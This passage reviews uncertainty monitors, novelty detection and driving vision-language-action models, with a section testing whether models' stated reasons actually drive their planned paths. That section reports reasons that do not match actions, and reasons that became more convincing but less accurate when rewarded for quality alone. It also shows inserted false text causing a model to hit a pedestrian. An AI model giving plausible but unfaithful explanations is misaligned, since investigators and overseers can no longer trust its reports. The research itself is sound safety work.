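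Corrupting an image tends to raise both the epistemic and the aleatoric uncertainty estimates, so *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) recommends checking each against an outside signal, such as how much human labellers disagree about the image. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the epistemic estimate followed the model's errors and the aleatoric estimate followed human disagreement. But the aleatoric result held only for data sets with labels that recorded the disagreement, and driving logs don't normally contain such labels.

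The split therefore offers a hypothesis about the failure that still needs testing. For the floodlit trailer, the engineers could add similar images to the training data and retrain all four networks. If the networks then agree that the lane is blocked, missing data was a good explanation. If they all output values near 0.5, the image was probably ambiguous.

### Distance from the training data

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data on which the model was trained. A common novelty score is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

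D(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

where e(x) is the list of features that the network's second-to-last layer computes from input x, μ_c is the average of those features for training images of class c, and Σ describes how the features normally vary. The formula finds the nearest class and measures distance relative to normal variation. Suppose that two unrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 2. An image that is 10 units from the average on the first feature has a score of 1, while one that is 10 units away on the second has a score of 25.

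A novelty score computed from a network's features can miss unfamiliar inputs if those features don't separate them from familiar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The novelty score had an AUROC of 53.7%, meaning that a random dog image scored higher than a random familiar image 53.7% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned features that separate them.

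Uncertainty is also a poor measure of novelty. ImageNet photographs that show several objects produce high uncertainty, even though they come from the same collection as the training images. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks, setting thresholds on uncertainty scores to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, these thresholds also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images.

More data can even make epistemic uncertainty a worse guide to novelty. As the training set grows, fewer parameter settings fit it, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty shrinks, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. When Li and colleagues trained a simple Bayesian classifier on more images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, it got worse at detecting images of anything else.

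### Unfamiliar inputs and ODD exits

A system can meet an unfamiliar input without leaving its ODD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a rare traffic sign that appears in only a few training images. The sign is out-of-distribution for a car's sign detector even when the car is well inside its ODD.

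The reverse happens if the shuttle drives at 45 km/h on a familiar street, exceeding its 40 km/h limit. A novelty score based on the camera images stays low because they look like thousands of others in the training data, whereas an exit margin would immediately show the violation.

An unfamiliar input isn't necessarily dangerous, and Hodge and colleagues criticise studies that equate unfamiliarity with danger. They describe a ground robot trained in buildings with white ceilings. Its network may produce a high uncertainty score in a building with black ceilings, although ceiling colour has nothing to do with avoiding collisions. If the robot hit a chair there, an investigator who relied on the score might blame the ceiling.

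### Explaining an alarm

Hodge and colleagues review methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs at every stage of development, and list explanation among the remaining challenges. They argue that explanations would let engineers understand and manage unfamiliar inputs, not just detect them, for instance by showing which data to collect next. They also mention that language models could write such explanations, but an explanation that reads well could still name the wrong cause.

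A more direct approach is to change the input and recalculate the score. Suppose the shuttle's novelty score before the collision was 40, and the alarm threshold was 12. If the score falls to 9 when engineers edit out the glare, but only to 36 without the rain and 38 without the trailer, the glare set off the alarm. The engineers would still have to rerun the drive without glare to find out whether it also caused the collision.

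Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, instead link uncertainty to named conditions before anything goes wrong. They apply their method to a car that parks itself:

1. List what the car must be able to do, such as detecting an obstacle, and the conditions that each ability depends on.
2. For each hazard, build a fault tree of the events and conditions that could lead to it. Use these conditions, with measurable limits, to define the ODD.
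3. Turn the tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a table of probabilities that depend on the events leading to it.
4. Add the object detector's uncertainty, estimated by Monte Carlo dropout, along with measures of how well the training and test data cover the relevant scenarios.
5. While the car drives, enter the current weather, lighting and speed, and calculate how much confidence the detector deserves.

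The same dropout score can lead to less confidence in heavy rain than in dry weather. An engineer could change the rain entry to "dry" and see how much the confidence rises. A raw uncertainty score doesn't allow this comparison.

The answer depends on the probability tables, though, and experts usually supply the first version. Until data from simulations or real trips replace their estimates, a drop in confidence "because of rain" mostly reflects what the experts already believed. The coverage measure is also crude, because it only divides the number of relevant examples by the size of the data set. Ten night images in a hundred would score higher (10%) than 10,000 in a million (1%). Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the system in CARLA with changing weather, but did not report how often its confidence fell before a failure or how many false alarms it raised.

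### Setting the threshold

Engineers need a threshold to turn a score into an alarm, and conformal prediction can set one with a known false-alarm rate. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses a version in which engineers record the highest score from each of n successful runs. If the next successful run is like the others, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 highest scores.

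With 99 successful shuttle trips, for example, the engineers could set the threshold at the fifth-highest of the 99 scores. The next successful trip then has a 5% chance of exceeding it and causing a false alarm. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applies the same idea to a threshold that changes during the run, because a score that is normal at one moment may be unusual at another.

This guarantee doesn't cover missed failures. A random score would satisfy it while catching only 5% of failures. The guarantee also applies only to successful runs in familiar conditions, as *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out.

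False-alarm rates can change greatly in a new setting. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) tested a different kind of driving monitor, one without a conformal guarantee. The monitor raised 2 false alarms in 5.9 minutes of ordinary city driving and 60 in 8 minutes on motorways, which were outside the domain it was designed for. The two rates aren't strictly comparable because the motorway recordings had five times as many frames per second, but that probably doesn't fully explain a rate more than 20 times higher.

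Engineers can also reverse the method and limit the share of dangerous cases that the monitor misses. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) did this in CARLA, with a target of missing at most 10% of frames in which the planned path would lead to a collision within 2.5 seconds. The yes-or-no alarms of two vision-language models had caught only 4.6% and 39.1% of those frames. One conformal version caught nearly all of them but also raised an alarm on at least 95.6% of safe frames. Making the monitor practical required a better underlying score as well as a better threshold.

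### How often the scores warn of a failure

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether uncertainty scores predict collisions. The study used paths planned for real recorded traffic and counted a plan as a collision if it came within a metre of another road user. Here, AUROC is the chance that a random colliding plan gets a higher score than a random safe one.

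For the UniAD planner, the spread of paths from Monte Carlo dropout had an AUROC of 64%. In simulated emergencies it was 50%, no better than guessing. An ensemble of five planners reached 82%, but only when each planner used a hand-written rule to check whether its path overlapped the predicted positions of other vehicles. A single planner with the same rule reached 79%, so the ensemble added little.

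Xiong and colleagues' own monitor did better, with an AUROC of about 90% on all four planners they tested. It is a small network that learns from past collisions which of a planner's internal signals and predictions come before one. This makes it a trained collision predictor rather than a general measure of doubt. Even so, its false alarms were frequent:

| False alarms | Collision episodes with a warning |
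|---|---|
| One every 2 minutes | 34–54% |
| One every 30 seconds | 71–84% |

The recordings lasted only 50 minutes, so Xiong and colleagues could not test the monitor at a false-alarm rate that passengers might accept, such as one an hour. When they let the monitor trigger the brakes in simulated emergencies, UniAD's collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. But every scenario in that test was dangerous, so the result doesn't show how often the car would brake unnecessarily in normal traffic.

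Warnings can come much earlier for drones. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, simulated thousands of flights around obstacles and looked for unsteady steering commands, which they call decision uncertainty. People labelled two sets of flights as safe or unsafe and as steady or unsteady. The researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, on normal flights. It raised an alarm when it reconstructed the heading commands badly. The reconstruction error is thus a novelty score for the drone's output rather than its input.

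| Measure | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe flights | 25 of 189 | 138 of 542 |
| Unsafe flights that people labelled unsteady | 64% | 89% |
| Unsafe flights with an alarm | 52% | 87% |
| Safe flights with an alarm | 10% | 10% |

The first alarm came an average of 50 seconds before the drone got within a metre of an obstacle in the first set and 42 seconds before in the second, which would have given a pilot plenty of time to take over.

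The false-alarm rate is a bigger problem than it looks, because the researchers deliberately generated difficult flights, which are unsafe more often than everyday ones. If only one in 1,000 everyday flights were unsafe and the second set's rates still applied, there would be about 120 false alarms for every correct one. An alarm before a crash also doesn't establish the cause. A narrow gap between two obstacles can make the steering unsteady and a crash more likely, even if steadier steering would not have prevented the crash.

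On some robots, the warning comes much closer to the failure. *LM-X* (2026) tested an uncertainty alarm on seven real robot tasks, including folding cloth. With the threshold set so that the alarm also went off in 10% of successful runs, it came an average of 1.54 seconds before the failure.

### Confident failures

Between 11% and 36% of the unsafe drone flights showed no significant unsteadiness beforehand. Such confident failures, in which the system is wrong but its uncertainty score is low, also occur in driving planners. The best uncertainty score in *Centaur* (2025) flagged only 62.8% of the frames in which a planner failed completely. *Centaur* also adjusts the planner during driving to reduce its uncertainty, but in one failure the planner's confidence in its original path was so high that the adjustment had no effect.

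Confident failures happen because a network learns only the distinctions its training rewards. Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has seen only cars and trucks. If a dog has the features that distinguish trucks from cars, the classifier may label it a truck with high confidence. An ensemble may not help, because all its members learn from the same data and can make the same mistake, as the four networks did when glare hid the trailer.

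Larger networks reduce this problem but do not remove it. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of the largest network they tested, using examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, and it still could not fully separate the two. Another remedy is to train a network to be uncertain about a collection of unusual images. In their tests, this improved detection on most benchmarks but cut accuracy by more than 10% on noisy or otherwise altered versions of familiar images. A car using such a network could be better at detecting strange objects but make more mistakes in fog.

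A monitor that relies on the planner's own perception can also fail when the planner misses an object. In one simulated crash, UniAD failed to detect a bus directly ahead, and a version of Xiong and colleagues' monitor that used only UniAD's internal signals predicted no collision. Across the four planners, 11–21% of collisions involved an object that the planner had missed. The monitor still gave most of the plans that led to these collisions higher scores than ordinary driving, so the internal signals retained some trace of the danger. But when Xiong and colleagues limited false alarms to 10% of safe plans, the monitor caught a smaller share of these collisions than of the others.

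Lowering the threshold seldom solves the problem. Suppose that on 60% of successful trips, the shuttle's highest uncertainty score was at least as high as on the trip that ended in the collision. An alarm sensitive enough to catch the collision would also go off on all of those successful trips.

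## Do the reasons a driving model states explain what it does?

An uncertainty score can't show why the shuttle carried on towards the trailer. If a vision-language-action model (VLA) had been driving, the log might contain a reason in words, such as "Keep speed since the lane ahead is clear". An investigator could safely conclude from this that the model had failed to detect the trailer only if the sentence reflected how the model chose its plan.

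### How a model writes a reason and plans a path

Alpamayo R1, NVIDIA's vision-language-action model for driving, starts from two seconds of camera images and the car's recent motion. A language model first writes a reasoning trace, often a single sentence (*Alpamayo-R1*, 2025). A second network then refines random numbers into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, which set the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. This network has access to both the trace and the language model's internal data about the images and motion.

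Write x for the images and motion, c for the stated reason and a for the path. The model draws

c from p(c | x), and then a from p(a | c, x).

The path can therefore depend on the reason, on the images directly, or on both. If the second network learns to ignore the reason, p(a | c, x) is the same as p(a | x). The reason and the path will still usually agree, because both depend on the same images. For example, a model may slow the car and output "slow down for the pedestrian" without the words having affected the path.

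NVIDIA's engineers first train the model to predict the paths of human drivers. They then fine-tune it on 700,000 video segments with written reasons, most of which come from language models such as GPT-5. The labeller looks for possible causes in the two seconds before a decision and checks what the driver did in the six seconds after it. Each label has to name a specific decision and only causes that were visible beforehand, which excludes vague remarks about things like sunny weather. But the labeller is still inferring why someone else braked or steered. The model learns which reasons go with which paths, but at this stage it doesn't have to work out the path from the reason.

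### Three kinds of test

| Test | Procedure | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Compare the stated action with the planned path | The reason describes the plan |
| Changed input | Alter the images and record both outputs | The reason and the path both depend on the images |
| Edited reason | Keep the images, replace the reason and let the model plan again | The path depends on the reason |

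The only way to test whether a model's stated reason affects its driving path is to edit the reason. Altering the images shows how they affect both the reason and the path, but the images could change the path without the reason playing any part.

### Do the words match the path?

Manalu and colleagues checked which side a model's path ended on in every scene where its stated reason committed it to going left or right. They compared Alpamayo R1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, with another driving VLA, AutoVLA.

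| Model | Scenes with a stated side | Path ended on that side | Median distance between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 202 | 187 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| Alpamayo R1 | 121 | 59 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 155 | 71 (46%) | 0.01 m |

The two Alpamayo models did no better than chance on this test, but the test probably understates their consistency. Some of their statements concern "nudges", small shifts to get round an obstacle, which NVIDIA's labelling rules define as temporary. A nudge to the left may be counted as a contradiction if the car has returned to the middle of its lane by the end of the path, or if the road bends right.

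Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, used the CARLA simulator to compare what models say about speed, rather than direction, with the speed they plan. ORION did best, with its text and plan agreeing at least 74% of the time in every type of scene and at every distance from the hazard. Alpamayo 1.5's agreement fell to 13% at 10 to 20 m from a stopped car in its lane. This is partly because the Alpamayo models brake early and are soon crawling, while their text still calls for slowing down.

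On agreement alone, an investigator would trust ORION's reasons and distrust Alpamayo's. Editing the reasons leads to nearly the opposite conclusion.

### Alpamayo R1 in noise and fog

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) used the same 1,996 clips and eight image alterations to test whether the model's path tends to change when its stated reason changes. They counted a reason as changed if even one word differed from the reason given for the unaltered image.

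| Stated reason | Pairs of clean and altered clips | Mean distance between paths | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10,525 | 4.1 m | 2.2 m |
| Changed | 5,443 | 21.8 m | 15.4 m |

The mean distance was 5.3 times larger when the reason changed. The distance is the square root of the summed squared gaps at 64 points, so dividing it by 8 gives a typical gap at one point, which was about 2.7 m when the reason changed and 0.5 m when it stayed the same.

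These figures measure the difference between two plans, and a different plan can be just as good. Darkening the images changed 39% of the reasons and moved 52% of the paths by more than 5 m on this scale. Yet the average error, measured against the human driver's path, rose by only 5 cm, so many of the new plans were probably about as good as the old ones.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also treated a changed reason as an alarm and called a path unsafe if it moved by more than 5 m (about 0.6 m at a typical point).

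| Alteration | "Unsafe" paths with a changed reason | Other paths with a changed reason |
|---|---|---|
| Slight noise (σ = 10) | 79% | 4% |
| Heavy fog | 60% | 10% |
| Severe noise (σ = 70) | 63% | 27% |
| All eight alterations | 65% | 10% |

This is a useful warning sign, especially when the disturbance is mild, but it misses about a third of the large changes. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower detection rate with seven types of disturbance at several strengths. Among the quarter of runs with the largest path changes, some part of the stated reason changed in only 48.4%. In one run, a change in brightness moved the path by 32 m as the car approached a stop signal, but the stated reason stayed the same.

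A car on the road could not use this alarm as it stands, because it has no clean copy of the image to compare with. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing the reasons from one moment to the next, but have not tested this. The wording of the reasons doesn't show that the image is corrupted either, since the model writes that the lane ahead is clear with the same confidence whether the image is sharp or badly corrupted.

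### Why the amount of change predicts so little

In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj found almost no correlation between how much a model's stated reason changed and how much its path changed. For each of the 5,443 pairs with changed reasons, they measured how similar the two reasons were by dividing the number of words they share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The correlation between this overlap and the distance between paths was −0.027.

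Their earlier paper reported a correlation of −0.54 between similarity and path distance, but the two results are compatible. The earlier paper used a different similarity score and covered all 15,968 pairs. In two-thirds of those pairs, the reasons were identical and the paths hardly moved. That is enough to produce a strong correlation even if larger changes in the reasons don't move the path further than smaller ones.

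Word overlap is also a poor measure of meaning. "Nudge left due to the stopped truck" and "Nudge right due to the stopped truck" share six of their eight distinct words, an overlap of 0.75, but call for opposite actions. "Slow for the car ahead" and "Brake because a vehicle is stopping in front" share no words but mean nearly the same thing. The near-zero correlation therefore shows that counting changed words is useless as a measure of severity. It does not show whether larger changes in *meaning* go with larger changes of path. In 71% of the changed pairs, the new reason still named the same kind of action.

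### Why a changed reason need not be the cause

Noise that hides a car ahead can change the model's stated reason and its path separately. Across the eight alterations, the share of changed reasons and the average path distance had a correlation of 0.99, but one would expect this if stronger disturbances upset both outputs. Within a single alteration, where every clip gets the same treatment, the correlation is weaker, between 0.38 and 0.64. The strength of the disturbance can't explain that correlation, but the difficulty of the scene could. The stated reason stayed the same under all eight alterations for about a quarter of the clips and changed every time for 2.5%.

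Randomness may also affect the results. Alpamayo R1 draws both its words and its path partly at random, and the study started each pair of runs from the same random seed. If the altered image changes the length of the sentence, the model may use more or fewer random numbers before it plans, and then build the path from different ones. The path could then move merely because the sentence length changed. This is my conjecture, but it would fit both the near-zero correlation with word overlap and the small rise in error. Running the clean images with several seeds would show how far the paths move by chance, but the paper reports no such check.

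Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the link "correlational rather than causal". In their one intervention on the text, they stopped the model from writing a reason. Its average path error rose from 2.01 m to 2.31 m on clean images, and it also rose under every alteration. Writing a reason therefore seems to help the model plan, but this doesn't show that the content of the reason matters.

### Removing the object that the reason names

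If a model's stated reason for moving right is a stopped truck, engineers can erase the truck from the images and run the model again. Manalu and colleagues erased objects from real footage in this way and reran AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. In all the edited scenes they examined, the new reason did not mention the erased object. This is good evidence that the objects named in the text come from the images rather than from stock phrases.

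The model's path did not always change when its stated reason did. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first generated an explanation that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck gone, the explanation changed to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. An investigator who read only the explanations would think that the truck had determined the car's position in the lane.

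*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) described changes to a scene in words instead of editing the images. It asked 13 models, ten of them built for driving, questions such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. For 1,000 of these questions, it also compared the planned path with a reference path for the changed scene. Models that answered more questions correctly did not plan better paths. Many overreacted to the imagined change or planned as if nothing had changed.

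This result is weaker evidence about stated reasons than it may seem. With only about ten driving models, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.6 to be distinguishable from chance. Nobody had driven the imagined scenes, so the reference paths came from a language model, with checks for collisions and realistic motion. A driving model may also be bad at answering questions about red lights even if its own one-line reasons affect its driving.

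### Editing the reason

To test the words directly, Manalu and colleagues kept the images fixed, replaced each model's reason and let it plan again. Any new text might disturb a model slightly, even if the meaning is the same. They therefore also tried a paraphrase of the original reason, and calculated

effect = (path change after the edit) − (path change after the paraphrase).

The table gives the average effect in metres. The last row is the path change when the cameras were blank, which serves as a scale for each model.

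| Edit | ORION | AutoVLA | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the reason | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Rewrite the decision | −0.02 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Negate the decision with a fixed template | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Blank cameras | 2.41 | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

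Removing the text affects ORION and AutoVLA more than changing its meaning does. For ORION, a rewritten decision has no more effect than a paraphrase. Alpamayo R1 responds to one way of changing the decision but hardly to the other two, so the exact wording seems to matter more than the meaning. Only Alpamayo 1.5 responds strongly to all three.

Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reason, however, moved its path no more than paraphrasing it did. The model can apparently plan much the same path from the images alone, although a contrary reason can change its path. Replacing R1's reason with filler had almost no effect, which suggests that much of the benefit of writing a reason comes from having *some* text in that position.

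Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasons and actions are weakly coupled, because changing Alpamayo 1.5's stated decision moves its path at most 19% as far as blanking its cameras does. I think this comparison is too demanding. Blanking the cameras should change the path enormously, whereas switching from "nudge right" to "nudge left" should move it by a metre or two at most. Their measure also covers only how far the path moved, not whether the change matched the new decision.

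Nguyen and colleagues tested whether changing the stated reasons shifts the model's plan in the expected direction. On an empty street in CARLA, they replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasons with text about a car or a pedestrian in the way, and held the random numbers fixed. The model planned to cover 0.39 m less over the next two seconds for the imaginary car and 0.35 m less for the pedestrian. An instruction to accelerate added 0.08 m. When they inserted the text about the car at every step of a drive, the vehicle had fallen 20 m behind after 5.9 seconds. As a control, they reinserted the model's own words, and its plans did not change. The effects on R1 were three to five times weaker.

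ORION's text also affected its plans, but the text didn't need to make sense to do so. One of ORION's own reasons for braking shortened the planned distance by an average of 0.44 m. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 m, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 m. ORION's words and plans agree so well because both respond to the same images.

The two studies agree that ORION's plans don't follow the meaning of its reasons, and that Alpamayo 1.5's plans follow it more than R1's do. They differ over how strongly that meaning affects Alpamayo 1.5's plans, partly because of the test scenes. An empty simulated street contains little that contradicts the inserted text, and NVIDIA trained the Alpamayo models on real footage, so simulated images may be harder for them to use. Nguyen and colleagues accept that their figures are probably upper bounds.

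They also edited the model's text to investigate a failure. On a quiet suburban route, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four trials while its text mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When the text told it to accelerate instead, it finished the route every time. The imaginary obstacles were probably part of the cause, but such a strong instruction might also have overridden some other problem. A plain statement that the road was clear would have been a fairer test.

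The shuttle's engineers could do the same by replaying the images and replacing "Keep speed since the lane ahead is clear" with "Stop for the trailer in the lane". If the model then braked, while a paraphrase of the original sentence made no difference, correcting the sentence would have been enough to change the plan. If the model still drove on, the original sentence would explain little about the collision, even if it accurately indicated that the model had missed the trailer.

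### Training reasons and actions to agree

*Alpamayo-R1* describes a further training stage that rewards the model for good reasons and for agreement between reason and path. Another AI model grades each reason from 0 to 5 against a reference. To check agreement, a program converts the planned path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compares them with the action in the text. The agreement reward is 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA tested this stage on a small, 0.5-billion-parameter version of the model.

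| Training | Grade for reasons | Agreement | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| Reward for reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| Reward for reasons and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |

Rewarding only the quality of the reasons made them more convincing but less accurate as descriptions of what the car would do. This is a problem for anyone who judges a driving model by how sensible its explanations sound. Rewarding agreement between the reasons and the car's actions fixed the mismatch, but it doesn't show that the reasons determine what the car does. A model can earn that reward just as well by learning to describe a path it would have planned anyway.

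Alpamayo 1.5, which did receive such training, is better evidence that the reward can strengthen the causal link, because editing its text has more effect than editing R1's. According to Manalu and colleagues, the R1 version they tested had only the imitation training, and the two models are otherwise the same. But Nguyen and colleagues report that Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, in which case the reward may not account for the whole difference.

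A stronger link between a model's stated reasons and its driving also carries a risk, because a false reason can then cause an accident, at least when the obstacle is hard to see. Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted the false statement that the road was clear. Alpamayo 1.5, which had always stopped without that statement, hit the pedestrian in all four trials. It hit a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four trials, but never crashed when the obstacle there was a stopped car.

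Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, take the training reasons from rule-based planners. They run the planners in simulation and record which safety rule applied, which manoeuvres each planner considered and which it selected. They turn this record into text and train a VLA on the text and the planner's path together. The reasons therefore match how the planner chose its path, which an onlooker's guess about a human driver may not. With three cameras, the VLA's average path error over three seconds was 0.47 m without reasons, 0.28 m with short ones and 0.26 m with detailed ones.

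Gao and colleagues argue that this ties the reasons to the motion "by construction". That is true of the training data, but the trained VLA is a separate system from the planner and could still learn to produce the text and the path independently. Its lower error might mean that it uses its reasons to plan, or that learning to write them improved its scene understanding. Engineers would have to edit the trained model's reasons and check whether the path changes to match to find out which explanation is right.

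## What explanations do safety standards and investigators need?

The shuttle's engineers can use any measure that helps them repair it. An assessor who decides whether the shuttle may carry passengers has to compare its safety case with published standards, and an accident investigator has to rely on whatever the shuttle recorded. Both may need evidence that a saliency map or a stated reason doesn't contain.

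### What the standards ask engineers to explain

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when every part of a vehicle works as designed but the design can't handle the situation. If glare hides a trailer from a working camera, the glare is a triggering condition. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi and colleagues go through the standards clause by clause and conclude that engineers have to list such conditions in advance and, after an incident, establish whether its trigger was already known.

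ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It treats explainability as a safety-related property and describes a failure as a chain of causes and effects. For the shuttle, the chain might be:

1. A floodlight shines into the camera (the triggering condition).
2. The perception network copes badly with glare because its training images included hardly any (the functional insufficiency).
3. The network leaves the trailer off the object list (the AI error).
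4. Planning keeps the shuttle's speed up, and it hits the trailer (the hazardous behaviour).

Safety analysis has to identify the errors, faults and insufficiencies in such chains. The document lists causal Bayesian networks and counterfactual analysis among the possible techniques.

AMLAS, the University of York's 2021 guidance on machine learning in autonomous systems, divides the safety work into six stages, from defining the system's scope to using it in service. Priyadershi and colleagues cite the last stage as one source for the requirement to locate the fault after an incident. Like the two ISO documents, AMLAS sets out what developers have to show and leaves the method to them.

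The rules are less settled in aviation, where EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the framework covers explainability, technical robustness and human oversight, and its requirements depend on an AI system's level of authority and its effect on safety. EASA's earlier guidelines separate the explanations that engineers and investigators need before or after a flight from those that pilots need while the system is working. A pilot has no time to interpret a map of influential pixels, though an engineer might learn something from one.

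### What vehicles have to record

Investigators can reconstruct a chain of causes only if the vehicle kept the right data. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as Regulation 185, requires manufacturers to monitor how their vehicles perform after deployment. Manufacturers must also fit a system that records safety-relevant data (UN News, 2026).

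A UN working document that GlobalAutoRegs summarises requires the system to store the time of events such as switching the automated driving on or off, an ODD exit, or a fallback response (what the vehicle does when it can't carry on normally). The system also has to store a continuous series of data on the vehicle's motion and sensors around a trigger such as a collision.

From a log like this, investigators could tell when the rain put the shuttle outside its ODD, how fast it was going and when it braked. To find out whether it would have stopped in lighter rain, they would also need a copy of the software that was running and enough sensor data to reconstruct the scene.

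Failures without a crash, such as the school-bus violations behind Waymo's 2025 recall, may leave a less detailed record. In March 2026, the UN working group was still trying to clarify what counts as a near miss and what recording near misses would contribute to safety.

By contrast, *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European car-parts suppliers' association CLEPA, warns that storing non-essential data would raise costs.

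The rules are also less quantitative than the records. According to the law firm Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), the draft of a related UN global technical regulation stated that a system's driving "shall not cause a collision" but set no objective numerical requirements. An investigator can calculate how far a system was from a limit in the manufacturer's ODD, but under such a text cannot compare braking delay, for example, with a legal limit.

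### Matching methods to the standards

In June 2026, Priyadershi and three colleagues at NVIDIA published a rubric for deciding which explanation methods can supply the evidence that standards require. They derived 19 criteria from AMLAS, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics. The criteria cover seven stages of a system's life: hazard identification, safety requirements, data management, model development, verification, monitoring in use and incident investigation. Hazard identification and incident investigation have four criteria each.

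| Hazard identification | Incident investigation |
|---|---|
| A directed chain from condition to hazardous behaviour | The location of the fault |
| The size of the effect | The root cause, as distinct from its symptoms |
| Control for hidden factors that affect both cause and outcome | Whether the trigger was known or unknown |
| A list of triggering conditions | Support for updating the safety case |

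They then scored six classes of method on every criterion, giving 2 points if the method's type of output satisfies it, 1 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. On the first criterion, for example, a structural causal model scores 2 because its arrows show what affects what. A counterfactual scores 1 because it shows only one path at a time. SHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values, scores 0 because its output is a ranked list.

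| Method class | Criteria satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Stated reasons | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM (a kind of saliency map) | 2 | 3 | 14 |

The first two classes count as causal and the other four as non-causal. For each stage, the rubric compares the best of each group:

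gap = (best causal score − best non-causal score) / maximum score.

A stage requires a causal method if the gap between the best causal and best non-causal scores is at least 30%. For hazard identification, a structural causal model scores the maximum of 8 points and the best non-causal method, the counterfactual, scores 3, so the gap is (8 − 3)/8 = 62.5%. Incident investigation and data management both have gaps of 50%. At the other four stages, the best non-causal method scores at least as high as the best causal one.

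Researchers do nearly the reverse. Kuznietsov and colleagues reviewed 84 papers on explainable driving and found that SHAP was the most common method. Priyadershi and colleagues found neither of the causal classes at any stage in that survey or in a second one.

### Do the standards really require causal methods?

The result depends on what "causal" means in a standard. Priyadershi and colleagues chose the strict sense, in which evidence has to show what would happen under an intervention. Engineers often use the word more loosely, for a well-reasoned account of how a failure happened, which an expert could write from logs and video without a causal graph. The researchers acknowledge that other readings would favour particular methods less.

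The paper describes some criteria as its own formalisations, which are further from the standards' wording than the others. These are two of the four criteria for hazard identification, one of the four for incident investigation and two of the three for data management. The case for causal methods is therefore weakest in data management.

SHAP's low score depends on which type of Shapley values is used. Causal variants define v(S) as the output after an intervention, in which the analyst sets the inputs in S and lets everything they affect change accordingly. The shuttle's values of 2 m/s² for the trailer's side and 1 m/s² for its reflectors already came from interventions, because the engineers hid the two cues in a simulator.

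A causal Shapley method would still produce a list without arrows and fail the first criterion for hazard identification. But if it fully satisfied the other three, it would score 6 out of 8. If it were counted as a non-causal method, the gap would fall to 25%, below the threshold. Engineers would still need causal modelling, though, since they generally need a causal graph or a simulator to calculate these values.

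The six classes leave out some of the most useful tests. Engineers can rerun a crash with an obstacle removed, or with a component's output replaced by the correct one. These are direct interventions and don't require fitting a causal model. If the shuttle stops once perception's output is correct, the engineers have tested a link in the chain that ISO/PAS 8800 describes.

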